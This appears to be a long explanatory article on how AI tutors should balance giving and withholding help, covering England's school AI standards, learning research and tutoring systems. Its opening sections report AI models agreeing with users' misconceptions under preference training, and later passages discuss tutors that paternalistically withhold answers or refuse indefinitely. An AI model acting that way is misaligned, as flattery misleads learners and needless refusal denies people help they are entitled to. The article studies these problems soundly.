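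It is also reasonable for a tutor to defer to the classroom sometimes, as Kasneci and Kasneci accept. For example, some textbooks count 0 as a natural number and others don't, so a tutor should follow the student's course. They also accept that blunt correction can put learners off. They count a reply as sycophantic only if it endorses or substantially blurs a misconception that the tutor ought to correct, so a warm or cautious correction doesn't count.

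### How preference training amplifies agreement

Shapira and his two co-authors trace the habit back to the comparisons. Take a message that contains a false belief, and let p be the probability that the model agrees with it before preference training. If the training pushes only lightly, the change in that probability is roughly

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

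Agreement increases if the reward model scores agreeing replies higher on average than corrections, and decreases if it scores them lower. The size of the change also depends on p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time but only about 0.02 for one that agrees 2% of the time. Agreement therefore changes little in a model that is already confident of the facts, which fits Arvin's finding that the small models were easier to sway.

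The rewards come from raters and depend on the average log-odds of their preferences. Counting how often raters prefer agreement can therefore mislead, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose the agreeing reply wins 60% of the votes in each of nine comparisons and 1% in a tenth, where it says something outrageous. The log-odds for the first nine add up to about 3.6 and the tenth adds −4.6, so on average the reward still favours correction.

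Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, increasing the number of candidates raised sycophancy on those prompts and lowered it on the rest. Preference training can therefore make a model more willing to correct people, and the reward models favored correction on most of these prompts.

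The researchers suspect that raters reward agreement partly because they share the user's belief. If so, the bias should be strongest when users rate replies to their own messages, though the researchers haven't tested this. It would matter for a company that trained its tutor on students' thumbs-up ratings, because a student who believes that 3x + 5 equals 8x is badly placed to judge a tutor who says otherwise.

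They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The penalty also needs a detector that reliably recognises agreement, and Kasneci and Kasneci's judges disagreed most about polite half-agreement.

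### The case that helpfulness already includes learning

One could object that all this describes a bad version of helpfulness. A friend who is good at maths and knows you have an exam on Friday wouldn't just read out the answers, and nobody would say the friend was following separate teaching norms instead of being helpful. On this view, helping people means serving their interests, including their long-term ones, and a model that hands over the answer fails to give the student what they need.

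The Model Spec supports much of this. It asks the assistant to show "big-picture thinking" about users' long-term goals and, unless there is evidence to the contrary, to assume that people have a weak preference for self-actualisation and the pursuit of truth. It compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who may politely push back when a request runs against the user's best interests. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* likewise calls for understanding the user's goals and giving critical feedback when appropriate. According to the release notes, an August 2026 update also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as misconceptions.

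The objection seems right about what helpfulness ought to mean. It describes less accurately how developers train models, since a rater who compares two replies still can't see what effect either will have next month. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

Even perfect training would leave two differences between an assistant and a teacher. First, under the Spec, the user makes the final decision, and the assistant should not pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor imply. So a model may suggest that a student try the problem first, but if the student says no and no developer has ruled otherwise, it should normally give the answer, whereas a teacher can insist that the student try. Second, a teacher has duties to people besides the student. Employers who rely on a qualification and classmates who did the work honestly have an interest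 in how much help the student got, and considering only the student's long-term good would not fully account for that interest.

### Telling a learner from someone who wants the answer

The garden problem in the Model Spec is to find the dimensions of a rectangle that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres. A student, a parent checking the student's homework, and somebody planning a vegetable patch could all send it in the same words, but only the student is likely to benefit from a hint.

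The model has to guess, and the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let p be the probability that the sender is a learner who would benefit from guidance. Let d be the harm done by giving that learner the answer, and c the cost of bothering somebody else with a question. Guidance is the better bet when

p × d > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (c + d)

If giving away the answer is three times as harmful as asking a needless question, the model should guide whenever p, the probability that the user wants to learn, is above 25%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. No one has measured these harms, and they would differ from person to person, but the calculation shows why a tutoring app and a general assistant can reasonably treat the same message differently. Nearly everyone who opens a tutoring app is there to learn, so p starts out high.

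The conversation may contain clues about which kind of help the person wants. The phrase "show your working" or a message ending in "(4 marks)" suggests an assignment. Ten numbered questions, each pasted in seconds after the last reply, suggest somebody who wants to be finished. The model could also ask. Asking takes little effort, but the Model Spec warns against unnecessary clarifying questions, and a student seeking executive help (the finished answer) can say so.

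OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. Homework reminders are meant to appear when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, and to steer them towards a guided study mode. Teenagers or their parents can also choose hours when that mode is on by default. The announcement gives no error rates for estimating age or detecting shortcuts. If the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, or a teenager's check of finished work for a shortcut, the user could get a lesson instead of an answer.

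### When withholding becomes paternalism

Paternalism means overriding a competent person's choice for that person's own good. An adult who asks for a spreadsheet formula has no duty to learn spreadsheets, and a chatbot that replied "What do you think the first step might be?" would be paternalistic and annoying. The Model Spec makes as many of its rules as possible easy to override, partly to avoid paternalism, and says the assistant should not refuse a request unless a higher-ranking instruction requires it.

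The objection is weaker when the students are children, whose parents and schools already make many choices for their good. It fails when withholding help is meant to protect other people. If a nursing student has to calculate drug doses unaided before treating patients, a tutor that refuses to do the exercise for the student is protecting those patients. And an adult who enrols in a course has usually accepted that the teacher will decide how the exercises work.

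Anderson and colleagues propose a way to handle the remaining cases, again for life advice. The user chooses whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with the user, or a coach that challenges the user. When the assistant pushes back, it gives a short reason tied to the user's goals, and the user can overrule it or change its role. Anderson and colleagues concede that some paternalism remains, because defaults and labels still steer people.

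This seems about right for adults who study on their own, although it gives a student's request when tired at night the same weight as their more determined choice of the coach that morning. Suppose an adult learning Spanish tells a tutor on Monday never to translate whole sentences, then on Thursday asks it to translate a letter from their landlord. The tutor should translate the letter because it isn't an exercise. If Thursday's request is instead for a sentence from the course book, the tutor can mention Monday's rule and offer a hint, but it should give the translation if the learner still wants it.

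## Turning teaching standards into testable criteria

Schoolchildren, unlike adults who study alone, can rarely choose how much help a tutor withholds. In England, the government has made much of that choice for them. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets safety standards for AI products in schools and colleges. Much of it covers areas such as harmful content, security and privacy, but an update on 19 January 2026 added a section on "cognitive development" that is unusually specific about how an AI tutor should teach.

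By default, a product should not give students final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should start with hints or partial steps and add detail gradually. Before it answers or explains, it should ask the student for input, such as a first step or what they understand so far. It should show a full solution only after a "genuine learner attempt".

In products with several modes, a student might be able to switch from a coach that gives hints to a writing aid that produces whole paragraphs. The department expects some friction before such a switch, or a teacher's approval. A developer could, for example, make the student wait or ask for a reason. Some older tutoring software delayed the final hint, which gave away the answer, but researchers who began studying such delays in the mid-2000s knew of no earlier test of whether they helped.

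Products should also give teachers reports on cognitive offloading, including how often students ask the product to think for them and how much of their thinking it does. The department's examples include clicking a button to reveal the solution, choosing "complete this for me", accepting an autocomplete suggestion that fills in most of the answer, and pasting text into an answer box. Pasting is weak evidence, since a student may have drafted the answer in a word processor. Another new part of the standards includes sycophancy and flattery among the forms of manipulation that developers should avoid.

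The first version of the standards, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), described outcomes and left developers to decide how to achieve them. The new part describes behaviour, which is much easier to test. A reader can usually tell from a transcript whether a product gave the solution before the child had tried anything, but not whether it is harming the child's development.

The government wanted to stop AI "acting as a substitute for cognitive development", according to the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*. The department's *Generative AI in Education* (2026) reports that officials prepared the update using expert interviews, a literature review and school discussions involving more than 1,000 pupils.

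### Who has to follow the standards

The standards are mainly for companies that develop or supply AI products for schools and colleges, though schools can also use them to judge a product before buying it. The department holds suppliers responsible even for standards that companies further up the supply chain have to meet, so a small company that builds its tutor on a model from Google or OpenAI can't shift responsibility to the model's developer. The standards cover products for educational settings, so they mostly don't apply when a teenager uses an ordinary chatbot at home.

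The part on cognitive development applies to products that students use themselves, such as personal tutors and adaptive courses. The department says exceptions to the default should be limited to "specific cases" and gives only one example, reviewing prior knowledge. A student revising last year's algebra could therefore see full solutions sooner than a student learning algebra for the first time.

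The standards are guidance, not law. The older parts list legislation that a compliant product would help a school or supplier obey, such as data protection and copyright law, but the part on cognitive development lists none. The standards include no penalty, though a company whose tutor hands out answers might lose sales to schools.

That could change under a certification scheme for educational technology, on which the department published a consultation in November 2026. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that the government would run the scheme and might make participation a legal requirement if too few companies joined. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools, and companies would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children", according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). That phrase is far vaguer than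 the January standards, and a certifier would still need to know what a tutor should do when a child asks for the answer.

The department seems to expect disagreement about this. According to the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, the department has been working with Oxford's education department on a public collection of imagined products and conversations that meet the standards, break them or fall in between. The collection could matter a good deal because the most important rule in the new part depends on the word "genuine", which the department does not define.

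### What counts as a genuine attempt

Anyone who wants to test a tutor against the rule has to supply a definition. Take the equation 3x + 5 = 20 again. One workable definition is that a student has attempted it if they send a message that

1. is about this equation, and not an earlier exercise;
2. includes some thinking of their own, such as a step, an answer with a reason, or a specific account of where they got stuck; and
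3. adds something that was not already in the question or in the tutor's hints.

The tutor passes if every full solution in the transcript comes after the student has attempted the same problem, even if the attempt is incorrect.

"Full solution" needs a definition as well. Suppose the tutor writes 3x = 15 and asks for x. It hasn't stated the answer, but it has done the step the lesson was about and left the student with a simple division. A sensible definition would count any reply that contains the decisive step. Someone then has to mark that step in each exercise, because the same reply could be a good hint in a lesson on division.

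The table applies this definition to some awkward cases.

| What the student does | Is it an attempt? | What the tutor could do next |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a blank reply or "idk" | No | Ask something smaller, such as what 3x means |
| Pastes the question again | No | Ask which part is unclear |
| Writes "7?" | Not yet | Ask where the 7 came from |
| Writes "I got 3x = 25 and now I'm stuck" | Yes, though it is wrong | Ask what they did with the 5 |
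| Sends a photo of crossed-out working with no answer | Yes | Respond to the last line that makes sense |
| Pastes a perfect solution within seconds | Impossible to tell | Ask for the reason behind one step |
| Says they have been stuck for an hour | Yes, once they say what they tried | Explain in full, then set a similar problem |

A blank reply such as "idk" is easy to classify but hard to respond to. One "idk" may mean that the student can't be bothered, but a student who answers "idk" to three successively easier questions probably doesn't know the method, and a fourth question won't teach it. Yet a tutor that applied the rule literally could never show this student a solution.

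Guesses cause the opposite problem, because if they counted as attempts, the rule would have almost no effect on multiple-choice questions. With four options, a student who crosses off each wrong guess is certain to know the answer after three tries. But a bare number is sometimes the result of real thought. A student who writes "5?" may have noticed that three fives are 15 and that adding 5 makes 20. The tutor can find out by asking, and the student's explanation then counts as the attempt.

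A badly written test would most hurt students who have been stuck for a long time. If a student works on paper for an hour and then opens with "I've been stuck for an hour, just show me", the transcript contains no attempt. The tutor should ask once what the student tried and accept any specific reply, without going back to the first hint.

Other parts of the standards could hinder this student. The Department for Education expects products to have default time limits, including a hard limit that ends the session until a teacher or administrator resets it. It doesn't specify how long the limit should be, so a student who works slowly could be locked out just before the explanation. The department also lists a sudden increase in help-seeking as a possible sign of crisis, so a student who asks for help six times in ten minutes might be referred to a support page when they need help with algebra.

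It may be better to act before an hour has passed. In one experiment, a logic tutor predicted when students needed help and offered hints unprompted. Those students did better on the final test than students who received no unprompted hints, and they wrote shorter proofs in less time. Logic exercises are easier to monitor than essays or open conversations, so a chatbot might not predict as well.

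The rule limits when a tutor may give a solution but never requires one, so a tutor that always refused would pass. A test therefore needs another condition, which could come from the department's expectation that products give help gradually. After each failed attempt, the tutor's next reply should include help that the previous reply didn't. After a fixed number of failed attempts, perhaps three, the tutor should give the solution. Three is arbitrary, and a teacher might reasonably choose one attempt for a tired eleven-year-old and five for a student preparing for a mathematics olympiad.

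Students will try to get the answer by typing as little as possible. Some users of older tutoring software clicked through every hint to reach the last one, and a student could write "3x = something, not sure" to unlock a solution. A generous reading of the definition above would probably count this as an attempt. A strict reading would not, but it would also exclude students who struggle to put their thinking into words, including some with special educational needs. Before relying on any definition, a developer could ask several teachers to label the same fifty transcripts separately. If the teachers often disagree about what counts as an attempt, the definition isn't ready to use.

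### Whether tutors should withhold solutions by default

A tutor that follows a rule perfectly can still teach badly if the rule is wrong. The ban on complete worked examples, in particular, conflicts with one of the best-known results in research on learning.

In 1985 the psychologists John Sweller and Graham Cooper published experiments on teaching algebra. Some students solved one problem after another, while others alternated between studying a solved problem and solving a similar one. The students who studied examples got through the material in much less time, and afterwards they solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. This result became known as the worked-example effect. Sweller argued that beginners with no method have to search for one by trying moves and comparing each result with the goal, which leaves them little attention for noticing the pattern in the solution.

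The students did better only on problems with the same structure as the examples, so the experiments do not show that examples produce transfer. The experiments also compared them with students who solved problems without a tutor. Software that checks each step and offers hints already spares beginners much of the fruitless searching. In three later studies with tutoring software, students who received examples as well as tutored problems still learned more efficiently than students who received only tutored problems. The researchers concluded that a moderate amount of help seemed to work better than more or less, but they could not yet predict which combination would be best.

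Students also have to study an example to learn from it. Teachers who collaborated on an early algebra tutor discouraged worked examples because they expected many students to read them only superficially. That worry applies at least as strongly to a chatbot, where a student can get another example by typing a few words.

Still, the worked-example effect is a serious problem for the English default, which treats an example much like an answer. Suppose a student who has never seen an equation with two operations is stuck on 3x + 5 = 20. The tutor solves 2x + 9 = 17, explaining why it subtracts the 9 before dividing, then asks the student to return to the original equation. The student still has to do the exercise, but on a plain reading the tutor has broken the default by giving a complete worked example before any attempt. The department would do better to distinguish between solving the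 student's exercise and solving a similar one.

Worked examples become less useful as students learn. Kalyuga, Sweller and two colleagues showed this in 2001 with trade apprentices who were learning to write programs for relay circuits, a kind of electrical switching system. At first, apprentices who studied worked examples did better than those who solved problems. As the apprentices gained experience, this advantage disappeared, and eventually they learned more by solving problems, an instance of expertise reversal.

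The department's only named exception seems backwards. It relaxes the default for students who are reviewing what they already know, while the research suggests relaxing it for beginners. The exception has some merit, because a student who has forgotten a method is partly a beginner again, and a quick reminder may do little harm. Prior knowledge may also matter less than the apprentices' results suggest. A later experiment compared worked examples, examples containing errors, tutored problems and unaided problems. Worked examples took the least time and mental effort, but the researchers were surprised to find no sign that stronger and weaker students benefited from different materials.

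Research on "productive failure" is more favourable to the department. Manu Kapur, a learning scientist, uses the term for lessons in which students try a problem before being taught how to solve it. Most fail to find the standard method, and the teacher then explains it. In two randomised experiments Kapur published in 2014, students who tried first did about as well on routine procedures as students whose teacher explained first, but better on questions that tested conceptual understanding and on new kinds of problems. Tanmay Sinha and Kapur later combined 53 studies and found an average advantage of 0.36 standard deviations for trying first.

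However, the same analysis favoured teaching first for children in roughly the second to fifth years of school. Greg Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller also found that teaching first worked better in two experiments with Australian primary pupils learning to calculate the efficiency of light bulbs. With more complex material, the pupils who had the explanation first did better even on unfamiliar problems. Sweller and Kalyuga are leading proponents of explicit teaching, and Kapur is the leading proponent of productive failure, so more comparisons by people with less at stake would be useful.

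Productive failure also supports only part of the default, which is asking for an attempt first. The full explanation that follows is essential to the method, so a tutor that asked for an attempt and then offered ten more hints would not be using the method Kapur tested.

The underlying problem is how a tutor should balance giving help and withholding it so that students learn the most. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who spent years building tutoring software, called this the "assistance dilemma". Withholding too much help is also a problem, because a stuck student may waste time or practise mistakes. The University of Freiburg's *Worked Examples and the Assistance Dilemma* describes the choice between a worked example and a problem to solve as one of the dilemma's main forms.

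Koedinger and Aleven did not expect either side to be proved right. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* recommends identifying which kinds of help matter, then finding the right amount of each. The criterion would therefore depend on the learning goal and what the student already knows. A beginner could see a similar problem worked in full straight away. A student who had already learned the method would have to try first and would then get hints. A student still stuck after several tries would get the solution, followed by a new problem.

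This fits the evidence better than one default for everyone, but it is harder to test. A reader would need to know what the student knew when the tutor replied, and few current tutors keep an explicit estimate of that. The conditions could also easily become too mechanical. Smit and colleagues, for example, found no benefit from the plausible rule of giving more help after each failure.

The department says it may modify its list as research accumulates. It also expects developers to publish a plan for each product's effect on children's development, including their hypotheses, the outcomes they will measure and when they will review them. A developer could use such a plan to compare students who see a parallel example first with students who have to try first. Because that comparison would test learning itself, this requirement may turn out to be the most valuable one in the document.

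### A fixed standard or the teacher's choice

Google's LearnLM team decided against a fixed standard for AI tutors. After publishing its work on LearnLM-Tutor, the team heard from schools, companies, non-profits and government agencies and conducted more than 20 follow-up interviews. It concluded in *LearnLM* (2024) that the ideal behaviour of an AI tutor was "prohibitively difficult to define". Learners differ in age, subject, language and culture, and their teachers differ in philosophy, so behaviour that suits one class may be wrong for another. The team instead let teachers and developers describe the teaching they want in a system instruction, and trained its model to follow such instructions.

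A tester would then check whether the tutor followed the instruction. The LearnLM team distinguishes hard constraints, such as "do not reveal the answer", from soft ones, such as "use a motivating tone". Even the hard constraint here requires judgment, because the tester has to decide whether 3x = 15 reveals the answer.

Three teachers might use the same tutor in different ways. Ms Ahmed is introducing equations and wants it to begin with a full worked example. Mr Brown is setting homework and wants it to give only hints. Ms Clarke is preparing students for an exam on last year's work and wants them to compare their answers with full solutions. All three instructions are sensible, and under LearnLM's approach the tutor would pass in every class if it followed them. Under the English default, Mr Brown's tutor passes and Ms Clarke's can probably use the exception for prior knowledge. Ms Ahmed's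 tutor seems to fail, although research on beginners supports her approach. She could argue that "by default" leaves room for a teacher's decision, but the narrow wording of the exceptions makes that uncertain.

The weakness of LearnLM's approach is that a tutor passes if it follows its instructions, even bad ones, such as a homework company's order to give full answers. A busy teacher may write one vague line and leave the rest to the model's default behavior. Quality would then depend heavily on who wrote the instructions, and parents would have no common standard for comparing two tutors.

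The two approaches also drew on the views of different groups. The LearnLM team heard mainly from organisations that wanted to use its models or work with Google, and from Google's own product teams. These groups knew from practice what developers needed, but letting customers specify the teaching also suits a company that sells one model to many customers. The Department for Education heard from more than 1,000 pupils as well as experts. Pupils know what it is like to use these tools, but they can't tell the department whether a worked example helps a beginner more than a hint does.

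A fixed standard protects students even when nobody has configured the tutor carefully. Schools can also easily test a product against it before buying, by asking for the answer to a homework question and seeing what happens. But companies may build only what the test requires, and a mistake in the standard spreads to every product that follows it. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, doubted that many of the tools in use or under trial in schools yet met the January update. If so, the standard could quickly improve or worsen many products.

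Neither approach works if nobody checks how the product behaves. The EDDS Institute told a parliamentary committee that existing certification schemes depend heavily on companies' own documents, with little independent verification. A school would learn very little from a supplier's promise that its tutor "encourages independent thinking". Certifiers would need to test the product with people acting as students who guess, plead and send blank replies, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the underlying model.

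The two approaches can be combined. The English standards already let a teacher override a hard time limit if the product records the reason, and the department could extend this to worked examples and full solutions. A certifier would check the tutor's default behaviour when no teacher had given instructions, and otherwise check that it followed and recorded the teacher's instruction. Ms Ahmed could have her worked examples, and a head of department could question a colleague after noticing that they had switched on full solutions for the whole year.

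## Prompts and instruction tuning

Ms Ahmed, who wants her class to start from a worked example, can ask for one in a system instruction and rewrite the instruction if the lesson goes badly. Developers who want more reliable teaching have options that take more work. They can have a separate program choose the tutor's next move, fine-tune a model on tutoring conversations or, if they own the model, include teaching data in its general training.

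### Writing a system instruction

For a class learning to solve equations, a short instruction might read:

> You are tutoring a 13-year-old in solving linear equations. Do not reveal the answer or the key step until the student has made an attempt. Ask one question per message and use no more than 60 words. After three failed attempts at a problem, show the full solution and set a similar problem. Use a motivating tone. Explain more when the student seems lost and less when they are doing well.

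The rules about attempts, questions and length are hard constraints, because a reply either follows them or breaks them. The requests for a motivating tone and for more or less explanation are soft constraints, which a tutor can meet to varying degrees. A simple program can count words and question marks, but it can't tell whether a reply gave away the deciding step. *LearnLM* observes that instructions about teaching tend to be complex, nuanced and hard to verify, which makes them harder for models to follow.

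The sample's rules can also conflict. After the third failure, the model has to give a full solution with an explanation, which may not fit into 60 words.

The high-school tutor in *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) has 20 prompts, and a small routing model picks among them. All 20 share the same rules against leaking answers but differ in strategy and tone. With "Coach", the tutor is warm and celebrates progress; with "Minimal", it is calm and brief; and with "Exam", it points out common mistakes. One prompt just tells the model to be the best possible tutor, without specifying how to teach.

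Anthropic's Claude supplies a longer instruction when a student sets up a learning project, and Northeastern University's *System Instructions for a Claude Learning Mode Project* (2025) reproduces one for a calculus course. Under this instruction, Claude should tutor students who want to understand something or work through a problem, but make flashcards, summaries and study guides immediately on request. If the kind of help wanted is unclear, Claude should briefly ask. The only firm ban is "Do not solve homework problems directly", and Claude may be unable to tell which problems are homework. The instruction also calls for a balance between Socratic dialogue and direct instruction, but Claude must decide when to move from one to the other.

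A model can follow instructions and still fail to adapt to the student. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, took 75 situations from an older tutoring system and removed one piece of context at a time from the prompt. If a model gives much the same advice when the description of the student's errors is removed, it probably wasn't using it. Adak and colleagues summarise the result as limited sensitivity to student errors where teaching ought to adapt. GPT-4o followed its instructions reliably but gave feedback that was too direct. Llama 3 (8B) scored higher for teaching quality but had trouble following instructions, including simple formatting instructions. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

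### Why behaviour drifts

A tutor that follows its instructions at first may stop doing so later. Adak and colleagues cite work by Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025) in which tutors instructed to write for a given level of language proficiency moved away from that level over long conversations.

This probably has several causes. A language model writes each reply by continuing all the text so far, and the instruction becomes a smaller part of that text as the conversation grows. The sample above has about 80 words. In the LearnLM team's tests, conversations with their model averaged 11 tutor replies of 174 words each, or about 1,900 words from the tutor alone.

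Earlier replies also act as examples for later ones. If the tutor has already finished two calculations for the student, it is more likely to finish the third. The student can also keep asking for the answer, and each time the model's general tendency to be helpful may override its tutoring instructions.

Rules that depend on the history of the conversation are harder still. To apply the rule about three failed attempts, the model has to work out from the transcript, for each reply, how many attempts the student has made and whether they were all at the same problem. In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026), which used simulated students, tutors that relied on a language model alone knew their subjects well enough but struggled to choose the order of topics, keep up the dialogue and assess the student all at once over a long session.

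### Learning modes in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Most students will never write a system instruction, so the main AI companies offer ready-made learning modes. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025 (*Introducing study mode*, 2025). Teachers, scientists and experts in pedagogy helped write its system instructions, according to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025). California State University, Northridge warned in its guide, *ChatGPT Edu study mode now available*, that the mode could behave inconsistently between conversations. It added that OpenAI planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models.

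OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* describes the current version of study mode, which is available on every plan and works with whichever models the student can already use. It can ask what the student knows, explain in layers, set quizzes and draw on uploaded notes or worksheets. Students can also ask for one worked example followed by a similar problem to try, which is close to what Ms Ahmed wants. Study mode doesn't work in projects or in custom GPTs (versions that users set up with their own instructions), so a teacher who builds a custom GPT has to write the tutoring instructions too. OpenAI still warns that study mode may sometimes give a direct answer.

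On the web, a student can leave study mode just by putting the cursor after the word "Study" in the message box and pressing Backspace. Parents can set study hours, but a teenager can still turn the mode off in each chat during those hours. Some schools and universities with their own ChatGPT workspaces can require the mode, and their students can't turn it off. England's Department for Education wants friction before a student switches to a less restrictive mode, and only the workspace requirement provides anything like it.

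Anthropic introduced Claude's learning mode to education customers in April 2025 and opened it to everyone that August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. It was then one option in a menu of writing styles, which Anthropic was removing by June 2026. Learning remains available as a "skill", an add-on that users have to find in a directory, install and activate in a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*. A student who mainly wants the homework finished is unlikely to do this. In 2025 Anthropic also gave its programming tool, Claude Code, a learning style in which Claude leaves small but important pieces of code for the user to write, as Anthropic's *Output styles* describes.

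Google's version is Guided Learning in Gemini, which Google's *AI and learning* describes as helping people "unearth the answer instead of just giving it away". Slides from a conference hosted by IUCC (2026), an Israeli academic computing organisation, list it as one of three AI tools that teachers can use to create activities in Google Classroom. On 3 November 2026, Phillips (2026), in *Designing responsible AI for learning*, announced that Google was bringing Guided Learning to its search engine and to Classroom itself, and changing the controls for schools. The move to Search could matter more than any rewording of the prompt, because a student who looks up a homework question there may never open a tutoring app.

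### Choosing the next move outside the prompt

A developer can reduce drift by moving the teaching plan out of the long instruction and into a separate program, which tracks the plan and gives the model a short, fresh instruction before each reply.

Puech, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Pedagogical Steering of Large Language Models for Tutoring*, built a system of this kind called StratL. They used it to make GPT-4o follow productive failure, Kapur's method of letting students try a problem before anyone explains it. After every message from the student, StratL goes through three steps:

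1. **Label the student's state.** A language model reads the conversation and picks labels from a fixed list. They cover the type of mistake, what the student is asking for, how far the conversation has got and how the student seems to feel.
2. **Choose the tutor's intents.** An intent is a goal for a single reply, such as giving a hint or asking the student to put an intuition into mathematical form. Fixed rules take the previous intents and the new labels and select the next intents.
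3. **Write the prompt.** Each intent has its own short piece of text, which the program adds to a basic tutoring prompt containing the exercise and its solution. GPT-4o then writes the reply.

In symbols, the second step is

next intents = φ(current intents, student's state)

where φ is a graph of rules that the researchers drew up with experts in productive failure. For example, suppose a student writes that they are lost and asks for the solution. StratL might label the message as a lack of confidence and a direct request for help. The rules could then select a hint, and the prompt would tell GPT-4o to give one without giving the solution. When a student shows some understanding, the rules favour questions that open the problem up again.

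The researchers first tried four versions of the tutor on students simulated by GPT-4. The two problems asked for a way to measure how consistent football players are and a fair way to divide voting seats among states. The researchers counted how many different methods the student produced on the football problem. They also gave the tutor up to four points for important steps the student found without the tutor revealing them or directly hinting at them. Each version had only three conversations per problem.

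| How the tutor chose its intents | Methods produced (football) | Points (football) | Points (voting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StratL's rules | 2.34 | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| No intents, basic prompt only | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| Always "ask for the next step" | 1.34 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| A language model chose them | 1.34 | 3.67 | 3.11 |

The tutor that always asked for the next step scored full points because it never gave a hint. The points system therefore doesn't distinguish good guidance from a refusal to help. The number of methods is more informative, and StratL's rules did best on that measure. They also beat a language model that chose the intents from a written description of the strategy, which suggests that describing a teaching strategy to a model may not be enough to make the model follow it.

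Puech and colleagues then tested StratL against the basic prompt with 17 ninth-grade students in Singapore, who each had 15 minutes with one tutor and one problem. On the football problem, students with StratL produced 2.6 methods on average, while those with the basic prompt produced no more than one. StratL scored more points on both problems, but the difference was statistically significant only for football. Only nine students worked on that problem, and the p-values were 0.046 and 0.05, so the result could easily change in a larger trial.

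The field test measured whether the tutor followed the strategy, not whether students learned more. Students who worked on the football problem rated StratL's helpfulness at 1.2 out of 3, compared with 2.0 for the basic prompt. The difference may be due to chance, but a lower rating would be expected for a tutor that deliberately leaves students stuck for a while.

Taking decisions out of the prompt also creates a new source of error, because a wrong label leads to the wrong rule, which GPT-4o then follows. StratL's labels scored 0.77 on a measure that counts both missed and false labels, where 1 is perfect. One student complained that the tutor kept asking them to check an answer that was already correct. An expert also has to draw a new graph for each teaching strategy.

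Other systems learn part of the plan instead of having experts write it. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* maps a subject as up to 20 topics and their prerequisites. A small program trained by reinforcement learning chooses the next topic, and a language model holds the conversation. This combination beat leading language models that did everything themselves. *AdaTutor* (2026) selects a teaching strategy to suit the student. Both have so far taught only simulated students.

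### Fine-tuning on tutoring conversations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model itself. A training example contains a conversation up to some point and the reply that a good tutor gave next, often with the exercise and its solution. The input might include the equation 3x + 5 = 20 and a student's message, "I got 3x = 25". The target reply could be "What did you do with the 5?" The model assigns a probability to each word of the target, and training adjusts the model to reduce

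loss = −Σ log p(next word | conversation so far, earlier words of the reply)

Only the words of the target reply count towards the loss, so the developer decides whom the model imitates by choosing whose messages to use as targets.

Real tutoring conversations are expensive to collect, and recording students raises ethical concerns, so researchers have looked for alternatives. CLASS, which Sonkar and colleagues published in 2023, used a language model to write both sides of conversations about college biology. Puech and colleagues object that nobody checked the quality of those conversations, which could contain invented facts. For MathDial, also from 2023, Macina and colleagues asked human teachers to tutor students played by a GPT model. Fine-tuning on these conversations improved models' tutoring. In 2024, Liu and colleagues published SocraticLM, a model fine-tuned to teach mathematics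 by asking questions.

The choice of examples can matter more than their number. Vassar and colleagues found serious quality problems in their first fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5, but a second version, trained only on the 528 forum answers that passed the filter, was far better. When a student's program used variables before giving them values, the original GPT-3.5 generated an instruction to initialise them, while the fine-tuned model generated a question about how the student could make sure that every variable had a value "no matter what". More than 600 programming students had access to the fine-tuned model, but the researchers had tried it on only fifty questions and left rigorous measurement for later.

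Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing knowledge. In *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024) fine-tuned two sizes of the open-weight model Vicuna on 648 CLASS conversations, training one version to write the tutor's messages and another to write the student's, including the mistakes. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy on school science questions (ARC), questions that invite common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) and a broad test of knowledge (MMLU).

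| Version of Vicuna-7B | ARC | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.2% | 50.4% | 51.0% |
| Trained on tutor messages | 52.1% | 52.4% | 51.3% |
| Trained on student messages | 40.6% | 36.1% | 50.8% |
| Trained on student messages with markers | 45.5% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Scores fell sharply when the model learned to imitate students, but hardly changed when it learned to imitate the tutor in the same conversations. The larger model showed the same pattern. Even when the model imitated students, the damage was uneven, and the MMLU score barely moved. Adak and colleagues cite this work as evidence that training on student–tutor dialogue damages factuality and reasoning, which is a broader claim than the results support.

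However, when the tutor version wrote short answers to the TruthfulQA questions, its score on one measure of overlap with reference answers fell from 51.4 to 47.1. It may have become less truthful, or it may simply have picked up a tutor's phrasing.

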